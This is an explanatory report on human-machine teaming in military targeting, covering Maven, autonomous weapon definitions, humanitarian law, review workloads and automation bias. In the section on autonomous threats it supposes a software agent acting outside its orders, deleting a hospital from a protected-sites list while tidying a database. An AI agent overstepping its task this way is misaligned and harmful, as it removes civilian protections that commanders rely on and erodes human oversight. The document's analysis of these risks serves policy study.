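# Human-machine teaming in military decisions and the regulation of autonomous threats

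## Human-machine teams, autonomous weapons and the law that governs them

A human-machine team is a group of people and machines that divide the sensing, judging and acting in one military task. For example, a drone films a road, software marks a vehicle in the footage, an analyst decides what it is, an officer orders a strike, and a missile steers itself to the vehicle. Armed forces have worked roughly this way for decades with cruder machines, but the machines now do more of the judging. Software finds and ranks targets faster than a human staff can, and some weapons pick their targets after launch.

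A human-machine team can kill people whom none of its human members meant to kill. Criminal law, rules of engagement and deterrence between states all start from what some person intended, and in these cases there may be no such intention. Arguments about this problem often go wrong before they reach the question of intention, because their terms are vague. For example, *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, a JURIST article by international law lecturer Elliot Winter, quotes a description of one American system as improving decisions "through human-machine teaming". The phrase leaves unclear which tasks the humans do and which the machine does.

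### Decision support and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets or actions and leaves the formal decision to a person. A target nomination is the system's proposal to attack a particular person or object. Human review is a person's check of that nomination before anyone uses force.

The system in Winter's quotation, the Maven Smart System, is the best-known example. Palantir, a data-integration company, builds it for the Pentagon, and every US combatant command was using it by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it works. Image-recognition models search live satellite and drone video and draw a yellow box around each possible target. After a user picks a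 target, Maven proposes and ranks the weapons that could strike it, with the time, distance and fuel each would need. The user then chooses a weapon and orders the attack. US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. Maven counts as decision support because a person selects the target and orders the strike, no matter how much of the finding and ranking the software does.

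Palantir representatives told the defence publisher Janes that customers can automate parts of the underlying platform to the point where an operator only has to approve a target and the system connects sensor to weapon. Rozouvan's *Special Report* describes trials in which a soldier gave this approval on a phone or tablet.

An autonomous weapon needs no such approval. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a policy directive, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". Selecting a target means identifying it, individually or as part of a specific group, for attack, and engaging it means attacking it. The Pentagon calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it attacks only what an operator has selected. Such a weapon may still find, track and prioritize targets and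 time its own shots.

The Bullfrog shows why that difference matters. It is a robotic gun turret that the American firm Allen Control Systems sells for shooting down drones, and commentators often present it as an autonomous weapon. Winter, in JURIST, cites it as an example already in the field. Sengupta, in *Allen Control Systems to supply Bullfrog weapon systems to South Korea, UAE*, calls it fully autonomous, with a human "on the loop". The maker describes it differently. The turret detects, identifies and tracks a drone and aims a machine gun at it; then, the technology site TechSpot reports, it presents the target to an operator, who must order the shot. The company added that software protections prevent the gun from attacking people or other designated targets by itself. Mathews (2025), who visited the firm for *Fortune*, described the same division of work between turret and operator.

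On that account, the Bullfrog is semi-autonomous as its operators use it. But this classification depends on the manufacturer's word and a software setting, and the same turret without those protections would meet the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. Roaten, in *US Marine Corps awards contract for L-MADIS autonomous weapon*, cites a company statement of 20 July 2026 that the US Army and Navy have already deployed the Bullfrog.

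The US Navy first installed Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, on a ship in 1980. According to the Navy's *MK 15* (2021), the gun can autonomously search for incoming missiles and aircraft, evaluate and track them, open fire, and assess whether it has destroyed them.

Armed forces can also use a weapon with less autonomy than it is capable of. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul, They Need an Update* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the arms company Anduril. It can carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether it attacks. A weapon's category therefore depends on both the weapon and how its owner has set it up, and outsiders often cannot see the settings.

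### Why human-set parameters leave a weapon autonomous

States negotiate over these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. The treaty's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) conducts the negotiations. Its *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, provisionally characterises such a weapon as an integrated combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The characterisation includes weapons whose users mean only to damage objects or to injure, and weapons whose target parameters a person has set.

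A weapon can select its own target even when a person sets the target parameters. Suppose a munition circles over a district with instructions to attack any radar of a given type inside a marked area before six in the evening. Which radar it hits, and when, depends on what its sensors detect after launch. The operator of such a weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or where or when, as the Turkish outlet Anews put it in November 2026. Somebody writes the target parameters for every weapon of this sort, so if that counted as selecting the target, no weapon would be autonomous. The Israeli Harpy drone, which could find and destroy radar emitters in the early 1990s, was arguably an autonomous weapon from the start.

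The U.S. Department of Defense draws the line in much the same place. If an operator selects a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, the weapon that attacks it remains semi-autonomous. Selecting only a class of target, such as a model of tank, is not enough. The test can be hard to apply. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the commander's selection still covers a single tank somewhere in the area, and therefore whether the swarm is now selecting its own targets.

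### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the public debate uses other terms, which describe a person's place in the "loop" of decisions from finding a target to attacking it. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person's approval before attacking. With a human on the loop, it attacks unless someone stops it. With the human out of the loop, nobody can intervene between activation and attack.

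Just Security roughly equates "in the loop" with the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with its operator-supervised autonomous weapons. The supervised weapons still count as autonomous under the American definition. Horowitz (2025) pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that American policy does not require a human in the loop, although Pentagon officials and foreign leaders often say it does.

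The labels describe when a person can act, but not what the person knows at that moment or what they could still change. The Bullfrog's operator is in the loop, but is given a target that the software has already found, identified and aimed the gun at. TechSpot objects, with some justification, that this reduces oversight to one decision, possibly made under pressure and based largely on what the software reports. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself, can make that decision an even weaker check. A person on the loop may have only three seconds to press an abort button. By contrast, someone who launches a weapon that attacks only warships, in waters closed to civilian traffic, is out of the loop once it leaves, but may still have had more influence over who dies than either of the other two.

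Scholars who want humans to be able to intervene disagree about what that means. A survey by Amanda Musco Eklund of Umeå University, reported by Winter in JURIST, found demands ranging from a power to cancel, suspend or modify an attack, through "sufficient time for deliberation", to direct control "at all times". A weapon could meet the mildest of these demands and fail the strictest while keeping the same human-in-the-loop or human-on-the-loop label.

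Diplomats in Geneva use a broader term, human judgement and control, for the human decisions and limits needed to keep a weapon's use and effects lawful. How much it requires is in dispute. The Pentagon's nearest equivalent, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has no fixed meaning either. In 2016 the US mission to the United Nations said the vagueness was deliberate because the right level changes with the environment in which the weapon operates.

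### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, mainly determines what "lawful" means here. IHL applies to autonomous weapons as to any other weapon, and the expert group recorded that its obligations fall on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, not on machines. Three of its rules come up throughout the debate, and an example involving one vehicle can explain all three.

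A covered truck carrying a dozen people leaves a village at dusk on a road that an enemy brigade uses for supplies. The passengers may be soldiers going to the front or families fleeing it.

Distinction requires the attacker to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. The attacker may strike the truck if the passengers are soldiers, but not if they are families fleeing the fighting, even if frightening traffic off the road would be useful. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, obliges its parties to presume that a person is a civilian if there is doubt. Software trained on pictures of vehicles checks whether an object resembles the trucks that someone labelled as military, and takes little account of the passengers. Classifying people is also difficult. In a 2023 submission to the expert group, which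 JURIST quotes, the State of Palestine warned that a system might treat all males of military age as combatants.

The proportionality rule applies only if the target is lawful. Suppose the drone's camera shows ten soldiers giving two children a lift. The attack is unlawful if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The law sets no fixed ratio between the two. Killing ten soldiers on the eve of an offensive may bring a greater military advantage than killing ten who are going home on leave, and a weapon's sensors cannot detect the difference. The rule also depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, so the number of people killed does not by itself decide whether the attack was lawful.

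Taking precautions means verifying the target as far as is feasible, choosing a weapon and a moment that will spare civilians, and calling off the strike if the target turns out not to be military. For the truck, this might mean watching for another ten minutes, waiting until it is clear of the village, or using a smaller warhead. If a family climbs out at the roadside, the attacker aborts. A person using a system like Maven can do these things if there is time, but there may be nobody to do them for an autonomous weapon launched an hour earlier. A person therefore has to take the precautions in advance, by limiting where, when and what kinds of object the weapon may attack.

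### Three kinds of autonomous threat

An autonomous threat is a machine, whoever owns it, that can cause serious harm through actions no person specifically chose. The term covers three different situations.

One kind of autonomous threat is an enemy's autonomous weapon. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence described as an autonomous loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target to crash into. Just Security relays reports that its onboard software can find and attack targets even where jamming has cut the radio link. These reports warrant some caution because they come at least partly from a party to the war. If they are accurate, a Russian commander meant the V2U to hit something, but no person chose the particular vehicle it attacks.

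A military's own system may also attack a person or object that the commander did not mean to attack, which is called an unintended engagement. The U.S. Department of Defense includes in this term civilian damage beyond what the law of war and the commander's intent allow. An unintended engagement can happen even when the machine has not malfunctioned. The department lists human error and faulty interaction between people and machines among the causes of failure, along with coding errors, jamming and decoys.

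The remaining kind is a software agent, a program that carries out a task in several steps using other software, that acts outside its orders. Scale AI has promoted "agentic warfare", in which such agents plan, test and execute actions alongside human staff, and Maven already includes a tool that provides users with interactive assistants, according to CSIS. An agent told to tidy a target database might, for example, delete a hospital from the list of protected sites because the entry looks like a duplicate. The agent fires no weapon, but a crew that trusts the list could later strike the hospital. Existing definitions fit this case poorly. The Pentagon's directive excludes cyberspace capabilities and anything that is not a weapon system, and according to Just Security, it is unclear where such agents would fall.

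### Pursuing a goal and intending a harm

A weapon can pursue a goal, in the engineers' sense, without intending harm. A system pursues a goal when it adjusts its behaviour to bring about some state of affairs. A heat-seeking missile does this when it turns to follow an aircraft, and it needs no concept of a pilot or of death to do so. A person intends a harm when they act in order to cause it, and many legal systems also treat a person as intending a harm if they act knowing that it will follow.

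Suppose an autonomous weapon destroys a truck carrying families because the truck's outline matched that of a military model. The weapon achieved its goal, but the deaths were not part of that goal, and no one on the team intended them.

Software agents make the distinction harder to see, because an agent built on a language model may write a plan that includes a harmful step as a means to an end, which reads like a statement of intent. Philosophers disagree about whether anything in such a system counts as an intention. IHL can be applied without settling that question, since it binds only people and the organizations they form.

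Several legal tests depend on a person's state of mind, which makes them hard to apply to autonomous weapons. A prosecutor must ordinarily prove the mental element of a crime, which is intention, knowledge or recklessness. Rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a unit may use force, permit self-defence against hostile intent, meaning a threat of imminent force. But a drone may turn towards a ship without anyone having decided on its course or speed. Lawyers and philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible for it. A lack of intent does not automatically create such a gap. An officer who releases an autonomous weapon over a road they know to be full of refugees' trucks may be held responsible for the deaths even if they intended none of them.

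## How a targeting decision is divided between people and machines

People and machines filter the information about trucks on a road before it reaches an officer. They determine where the sensors point, which shapes count as vehicles and which of those vehicles look military.

Armed forces plan attacks on bridges, depots and other fixed targets days in advance. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* calls this deliberate targeting, and it normally looks 72 to 96 hours ahead. Dynamic targeting covers targets that emerge during the current day, and planners must do the same work before the chance to strike passes. For example, a truck leaving a village may be out of sight in twenty minutes.

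### One truck, from sensor to strike

Suppose a human-machine team using a system like Maven detects the covered truck from the earlier example, which has a dozen people under its canvas. The details are invented, but the steps follow American practice.

Detection starts with more data than people can review. US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS, and an executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the firm's images. An image-recognition model therefore goes through the drone video first and draws a box around any shape that scores above a set threshold. If it boxes a truck, the analyst can dismiss the detection or send the drone back for a closer look. The analyst can't act on a vehicle the model missed unless someone happens to be watching the raw video.

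To identify the truck, the software combines the boxed image with data from other sensors, such as the truck's position and nearby radio signals. It compares the outline with pictures that people labelled earlier and proposes a label, such as "military cargo truck". A language model may also find a pattern, for example that similar trucks have driven to the enemy brigade's depot on each of the last four evenings. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, has described language models finding such patterns in thousands of detections. The analyst sees the label on a map and can overrule it, call for another sensor or wait. If the analyst waits and the drone loses the truck behind a hill, the team generally has to find it again.

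At nomination, software scores the truck against other candidates according to the commander's priorities and places it in a queue, perhaps ninth, below a radar and above a fuel store. A targeting officer can move it up or down or remove it. The queue contains no record of the vehicles that the earlier steps discarded.

The legal and collateral-damage assessments come next. Planners start from the nomination, the available weapons and a list of places that forces must not attack. US forces have kept this list under rules such as those in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), which a later version has replaced. According to Defense Daily, the planners assess the likely effects of different weapons and recommend ways to reduce harm to civilians. Software can check the truck's position against the list, draw each warhead's blast radius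 on a map and estimate how many people are inside it. After seeing these results, the planner can still choose a smaller warhead or a later moment, and a military lawyer can advise against the strike.

A collateral-damage estimate counts bystanders, so it leaves out civilians who have been mistaken for soldiers. If a truck carrying twelve civilians is labelled "military cargo truck", the team will presumably take them for soldiers and not count them, however carefully it calculates the blast radius.

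The commander then receives an image, a label, an estimate and a ranked list of weapons, and can approve, refuse, postpone or ask questions. The ranking reflects time, distance and fuel, so a person may have to argue for a slower weapon with a smaller warhead. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that people used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems to get from a target to an order. A single system saves time, but it probably also removes some occasions when a person moving a detection would have looked at it again.

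Once the order goes out, the weapon's guidance system does most of the steering while the team watches the video. Someone can still divert the weapon if its data link is working and it has enough flight time left.

Assessment begins with new video of the same spot. Software can compare it with the earlier images and mark the truck as destroyed. A person reviewing the video can order a second strike or report that civilians may have died, but the wreckage may not show who was inside. If the team mistakenly records the truck as military and engineers later train the model on that record, the training data will include the model's original mistake as a correct identification.

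### How early automation narrows later choices

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work of people and automated systems into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, from not at all to completely. In the truck example, detecting the truck is acquiring information; identifying it, ranking it and estimating the damage are analysis; approving the attack is choosing an action; and the attack itself is carrying it out. Assessment then starts the cycle again. A system like Maven automates much of the first two functions and leaves the third to a person.

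Software can shape a commander's choice even when the commander makes the final decision. Parasuraman and colleagues cautioned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Suppose 400 vehicles are moving through a district. The detection model marks 60 of them, the identification software labels 12 of those as military, and the ranking software shows the commander 3, any or none of which the commander may attack. The commander has a real choice, but software has already ruled out 397 vehicles, and the commander must judge the other 3 on evidence that came through the same software.

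Human staffs filtered targets long before computers did, and no commander saw everything. But a commander could ask an analyst why a truck was on the list, and the analyst could explain or admit to guessing. It is harder to get such an answer from software. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) relays the journalist Katrina Manson's account of an army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the machine had flagged each target.

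However, early automation can improve the later choice by giving people more time to examine each target properly. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, told an interviewer that staff used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If software gathers the data, whether people examine each target more carefully depends largely on how many more targets they have to review.

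### How much time each review gets

If *k* people review *n* nominations during a period *T*, the average time available for each nomination is

*t = kT/n*

Four reviewers on an eight-hour shift have 1,920 minutes between them. If they receive 96 target nominations, they can spend 20 minutes on each, which is enough to check another sensor or call someone. If new software raises the number to 960 and the staff stays the same, they can spend only two minutes on each. Keeping the 20 minutes would take 40 reviewers.

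Reviewers usually have less time per target than this average, because they take breaks and have other work, and nominations arrive in bursts. If 40 of the original 96 arrive within one hour, each gets six minutes. If two people must check every target separately, each check gets three. A team can partly make up for this by spending ten seconds on a tank in open desert and an hour on a truck near a village, but only if it can tell the easy cases from the hard ones before reviewing them.

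Manson reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models, and 5,000 afterwards. Spending ten minutes on each of 5,000 targets would require about 35 reviewers on duty at all times, or just over 100 people in three shifts. The US military could supply that many, but the best-known claim for Maven's efficiency is that it needs fewer people. CSIS reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of an Iraq war cell that had more than 2,000 staff behind it. If those 20 people each worked eight hours and did nothing but review, they could spend just under two minutes on each of 5,000 targets. The comparison is rough, since the cell served a single corps and not every target that Maven can process reaches a reviewer.

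### Four ways to divide the work

Teams divide the four functions very differently depending on the weapon and the time available.

| Arrangement | Acquiring and analysing information | Choosing the action | Carrying it out | Last chance for a person to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target-nomination system | Mostly software; analysts check its labels | A person, from a ranked list | A crew or guided weapon, on a person's order | During the weapon's flight, if it has a data link |
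| Air-defence battery in automatic mode | Radar and software | Software, within the crew's settings | Software | Seconds before firing |
| Drone that completes its attack after losing its link | Operator, by video; then onboard software | Operator, before the link fails | Onboard software | The moment the link fails |
| One operator supervising an armed swarm | The drones and software that merges their data | Operator sets the task; software divides it up | The drones | Depends on the link and the number of drones |

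Target-nomination systems are widely used. Pentagon officials quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) said that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, and that it helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the Iran war. That is about 340 a day, in line with the 300 to 500 that Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) attributes to CSIS. NATO (2026) announced that its own version had reached full technical operational capability on 22 June. Of the four arrangements, this one leaves the most room for human review, as long as there are not too many nominations for people to review.

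An air-defence battery in automatic mode leaves its crew almost no time to judge a target. Suppose a missile flying at 300 metres a second appears over the horizon 15 kilometres away, 50 seconds from impact. If the radar needs 10 seconds to confirm the track and the interceptor needs 20 to fly out, the crew has 20 seconds to look at a symbol on a screen with a speed and a heading. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, points out that the crews of existing systems may have only seconds, too little for any critical assessment of the target. The decision that matters is made earlier, when someone switches on automatic mode and chooses the settings for direction, speed and height. Relying on automatic mode is reasonable for a warship alone at sea with a gun like Phalanx, because few things other than missiles come at it low and fast, but it is much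 less reasonable near an airport.

A drone can also complete an attack after jamming cuts its link. The operator watches the drone's video, picks a vehicle and locks on. Onboard software stores the vehicle's appearance and steers towards it, so the drone can fly the last kilometre with no signal. The operator has chosen the target but cannot call off the attack if children appear beside it. Bode cites reports from 2023 and 2024 that Ukrainian forces use loitering munitions that strike without human approval in this final stage. In the Pentagon's terms, the drone is semi-autonomous if the operator locked on before the link failed. It is an autonomous weapon if it looks for its own target once the jamming starts, as Russia's V2U reportedly does, though the two attacks would look the same to someone on the ground.

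Each drone in a swarm follows fairly simple local rules, which together produce the group's behaviour, so the operator does not steer individual aircraft. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) deals mainly with disaster response, but Longo wrote it for a Dutch project that also develops swarms for armed forces. In Longo's account, the operator supervises through a combined display of information that software has already filtered, merged, scored and prioritised. Some designs also shift tasks to the software when the operator seems overloaded. That may keep the operator functioning, but it gives the software more of the judgement when there is most to decide. If 20 armed drones each proposed one target within ten minutes, a single operator would have 30 seconds for each.

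*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should command machines in such cases instead of trying to control each one. The idea comes from "mission command", in which a commander sets out the purpose, the acceptable risk and the desired result, and leaves subordinates to work out the rest. It suits teams with many robots and unreliable radio links. But mission command depends on mutual trust and shared understanding, and Hepworth and colleagues judge that machines can meet several of its principles only in some contexts. For example, a drone will probably carry out an order even when a lieutenant might notice that it no longer makes sense.

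### The military case for teaming

Armed forces accept these limits on human choice largely because they fear losing to an enemy that accepts them first. *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* (Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues, 2024), a guide for British and American policymakers, sets out much of the case. People are generally better at tasks that depend on context, and machines at handling large volumes of data and at fast, precise repetition, so a team of both should outperform either alone. It can assess a situation and act on it sooner. If software does staff work, a small headquarters can direct more weapons, including uncrewed ones cheap enough to lose. Robots can also scout or attack in heavily defended airspace without putting a crew at risk.

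Jamming is another reason, and a strong one. A force could order its drones to abort whenever they lose contact, but the enemy could then stop them all by jamming their signals.

The promise that fewer people will be in danger is less certain. Kaushal and colleagues warn that the machines will need repair and supply crews, perhaps in large numbers, and that an enemy who cannot reach the operators on the battlefield may attack them elsewhere. In 1991, for example, Iraq hit an American barracks in Saudi Arabia with a ballistic missile.

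The published evidence on speed is mostly about output. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour, but its figures are for productivity. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven's AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Bode also doubts that human and machine strengths simply add up. Giving a task to a machine creates new human weaknesses, because people are poor at staying alert while watching a system that is usually right.

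### Who decided to attack the truck?

Suppose the truck's passengers were families fleeing the village, and the strike killed all twelve. The commander approved the strike, but it also depended on a model that misclassified the truck's outline, the people who labelled the model's training images, an engineer who set the detection threshold, an analyst who did not correct the model's label, and a planner whose estimate left out the passengers. If the model had classified the truck correctly, or any one of these people had acted differently, the strike might well not have happened.

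Bode calls this distributed agency, meaning that the capacity to decide and act arises from the interaction between people and machines, and either can have the larger role. In RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming’s Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made*, Peter Layton more simply describes a team's agency as the sum of its human and artificial intelligence, with designers choosing how much weight each gets. He worries that the machine's contribution will favour things that are easy to count, such as destroyed trucks, over things that are not, such as a brigade's willingness to go on fighting. Layton suggests that decision-support software may even have helped push the war in Ukraine towards static, attritional fighting in 2023, though he concedes that nobody can prove it.

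The attack required the commander's approval, so an officer could fairly say that the commander made the decision. That is correct about authority, but it leaves out most of what led to the attack on this particular truck.

Dividing the work of targeting is not new. General Margaret Woodward, who led US Air Forces Africa during the 2011 air campaign over Libya, said that a supporting targeting centre had developed about 75 per cent of the targets and 90 per cent of the calculations that matched weapons to them. With software, some of the work is now done by systems that cannot explain their results. An unsure analyst can say so, whereas Bode lists the inability to say "I don't know" among the typical traits of AI systems.

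Bode wants armed forces to map the balance between people and machines at each step, and suggests that a heavy machine role may be less of a problem in data processing than in target nomination. The truck example shows that the two steps would be hard to separate. Software labelled the truck as military during data processing, and everyone who handled the nomination afterwards treated that label as fact.

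## How machine errors get past human review

In the truck example, software mislabelled one vehicle, and an analyst, a planner and a commander each had a chance to correct the label. Armed forces rely on human review to catch such mistakes. But a reviewer needs a reason to doubt the machine and a way to check its output, and reviewers often lack one or both because of the conditions they work under.

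### How many wrong targets get through

Let *e* be the share of target nominations that are wrong, *d* the chance that a reviewer rejects a wrong nomination, and *f* the chance that a reviewer rejects a correct one. Out of all nominations, reviewers then approve a fraction *e*(1 − *d*) wrongly and a fraction (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) correctly. The share of approved targets that are wrong is therefore

*e*(1 − *d*) / [*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)]

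Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong, so *e* is 0.10. Careful reviewers might reject 80 of the 100 wrong nominations and 45 of the 900 correct ones. They would then approve 875 targets, of which 20 are wrong. Hurried reviewers might reject only 20 wrong nominations and 9 correct ones. They would approve 971 targets, of which 80 are wrong.

| Per 1,000 nominations | *e* | *d* | *f* | Wrong targets approved | Correct targets rejected | Wrong share of approvals |
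|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 10% |
| Careful reviewers | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 20 | 45 | 2.3% |
| Hurried reviewers | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 80 | 9 | 8.2% |
| Hurried reviewers, better software | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 16 | 10 | 1.6% |

The hurried reviewers do little better than no review at all, yet both teams could truthfully report that a person approved every target.

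Better software can make up for poor review. If only 20 nominations in 1,000 are wrong, even hurried reviewers let through fewer wrong targets than the careful ones did with the worse software. An armed force therefore has a reasonable argument for spending its money on the model, but it has to know *e* for the place where it is fighting. A model that mislabels 2 per cent of vehicles in open desert may do much worse in a town where soldiers and farmers drive the same trucks.

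Even a low error rate can also produce many wrong targets when a system generates targets quickly. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) contrasts a human-led process that might find 100 legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that could generate 50 a day. If 2.3 per cent of approved targets were wrong in both cases, a force that attacked every approved target would hit two or three wrong targets a year with the human-led process and more than one a day with the AI system.

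### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias produces errors of commission and errors of omission. A reviewer makes an error of commission by acting on wrong advice, for example by approving the truck because of its label although the video shows bedding tied to the roof. A reviewer makes an error of omission by failing to act because the machine raised no alert. For example, a planner might leave a clinic out of the damage estimate because the software did not flag it. The formula above covers only errors of commission, so it understates what can go wrong. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that for this reason, putting a person in front of the machine can create a false sense of security.

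Automation bias gets worse when a system has long been reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. The same could happen in targeting. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each nomination gets through 48 in an eight-hour shift. If 2 per cent are wrong, that is about one per shift, and the reviewer may never find out which it was. Someone who approves everything is right about 47 times out of 48, and will probably come to regard checking as a waste of time.

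Reviewers also lose situational awareness, their own understanding of what is happening around the target. An analyst who has watched a village road for a week may know that families travel on it at dusk, but a reviewer who receives only a still image, a label and a button does not know this and cannot tell what would be unusual. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) connects this loss with jobs that reduce people to passive monitoring and clicking.

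Over months or years, reviewers can lose the skill they need to catch a machine's errors. An analyst who stops identifying vehicles from raw video gets worse at it, and new recruits may never learn. There is some experimental evidence that people also pick up the machine's mistakes. In one experiment in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants who had classified images with help from a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. They also carried the bias over to ambiguous images. If a force plans to fall back on human judgement when its software fails, the software may already have weakened or biased that judgement.

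Alert overload is another problem. If software warns of a possible civilian building close to almost every proposed strike, and most of the warnings are false, staff learn to dismiss them, including the true ones.

The evidence for these last few mechanisms comes mostly from outside the armed forces. Ahmed and colleagues draw on hospitals for alert fatigue and on office work for lost skill. Both problems seem likely to occur in a targeting cell, but nobody can estimate *d* for targeting from hospital or office evidence.

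### Reviewers who see only what the machine saw

A skilled and attentive reviewer may still miss most of a machine's errors if the two tend to make the same ones.

A reviewer working alone from the drone video might misjudge 100 of the 1,000 nominated vehicles. The software has also misjudged 100. If the two sets of mistakes are unrelated, they overlap on about 10 vehicles, and the reviewer catches the other 90 machine errors. But if both go wrong mainly on old army trucks that farmers have bought and repainted, the mistakes might overlap on 60 vehicles. The reviewer is still 90 per cent accurate but now catches only 40 of the machine's errors, and the share of approvals that are wrong rises from 1.2 to 6.5 per cent.

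When the person and the machine have the same error rate *h*, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the relationship is simple:

*d* = (1 − *h*)(1 − *ρ*)

If a human reviewer errs in 10% of cases (*h* = 0.10), they catch 90% of the machine's errors (*d* = 0.9) when their errors are unrelated to the machine's, about 40% when the correlation between the two (*ρ*) is 0.56, and none when they always err where the machine does.

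Several features of a targeting cell raise *ρ*. The reviewer usually looks at the same video that misled the model, and the video doesn't show who is under the truck's canvas, however long the reviewer looks. The reviewer also sees the model's label before forming a view, which makes an ambiguous shape look more like a military truck. And if analysts learned to recognise vehicles from the same labelled pictures as the model, they may have learned the same wrong cues.

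To solve this, the reviewer needs evidence with different weaknesses from the video's, such as data from a second sensor, an intercepted call or information from someone who knows the village. Watching the video more carefully is not enough. Getting this other evidence takes time, and a system that merges everything onto one screen may make it harder to tell whether two pieces of evidence are independent.

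### Rejecting correct advice

Reviewers can also trust a machine too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2014) used the term algorithm aversion for cases where people prefer human forecasters to algorithms that forecast better. According to Ahmed and colleagues, a single visible failure can put users off an otherwise accurate system.

In the formula, aversion raises *f*. The careful reviewers above rejected 45 correct targets, and one of those might be a radar that later guides a missile to an aircraft. Aversion can endanger soldiers and sometimes protects civilians, but it can also harm civilians when a crew refuses to believe a machine that has correctly identified something as civilian. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin put the US warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, in this category.

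Sometimes it is safest for a human operator not to intervene. Kahn describes how US Navy pilots keep their hands off the stick while a catapult launches their F/A-18, because manual corrections make a crash more likely. The pilot still monitors the launch and remains responsible for the aircraft. The comparison with targeting is limited because a catapult launch is much the same every time and everyone can see whether it worked.

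### Earlier experiments on reliance

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. In most rounds they then received an opinion from a supposed human analyst or AI algorithm, which was right or wrong at random. They could then change their answer, and did so 23 per cent of the time.

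People moderately familiar with AI deferred to the algorithm most often. They changed their answers 29 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for the least familiar and 22 per cent for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand.

Switching is an imperfect measure of automation bias, because a person who switches to the right answer has used the advice well. Participants also averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, about the 2.5 expected from guessing, which gave many of them good reason to take advice from any source.

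*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much more deference in simulated drone strikes. Participants were first reminded that mistakes could kill children. They then saw a quick series of images, each marked as containing enemies or civilian allies, and had to remember which mark had appeared on one of them. After answering and stating their confidence, they heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot described itself as fallible, and its opinions were random.

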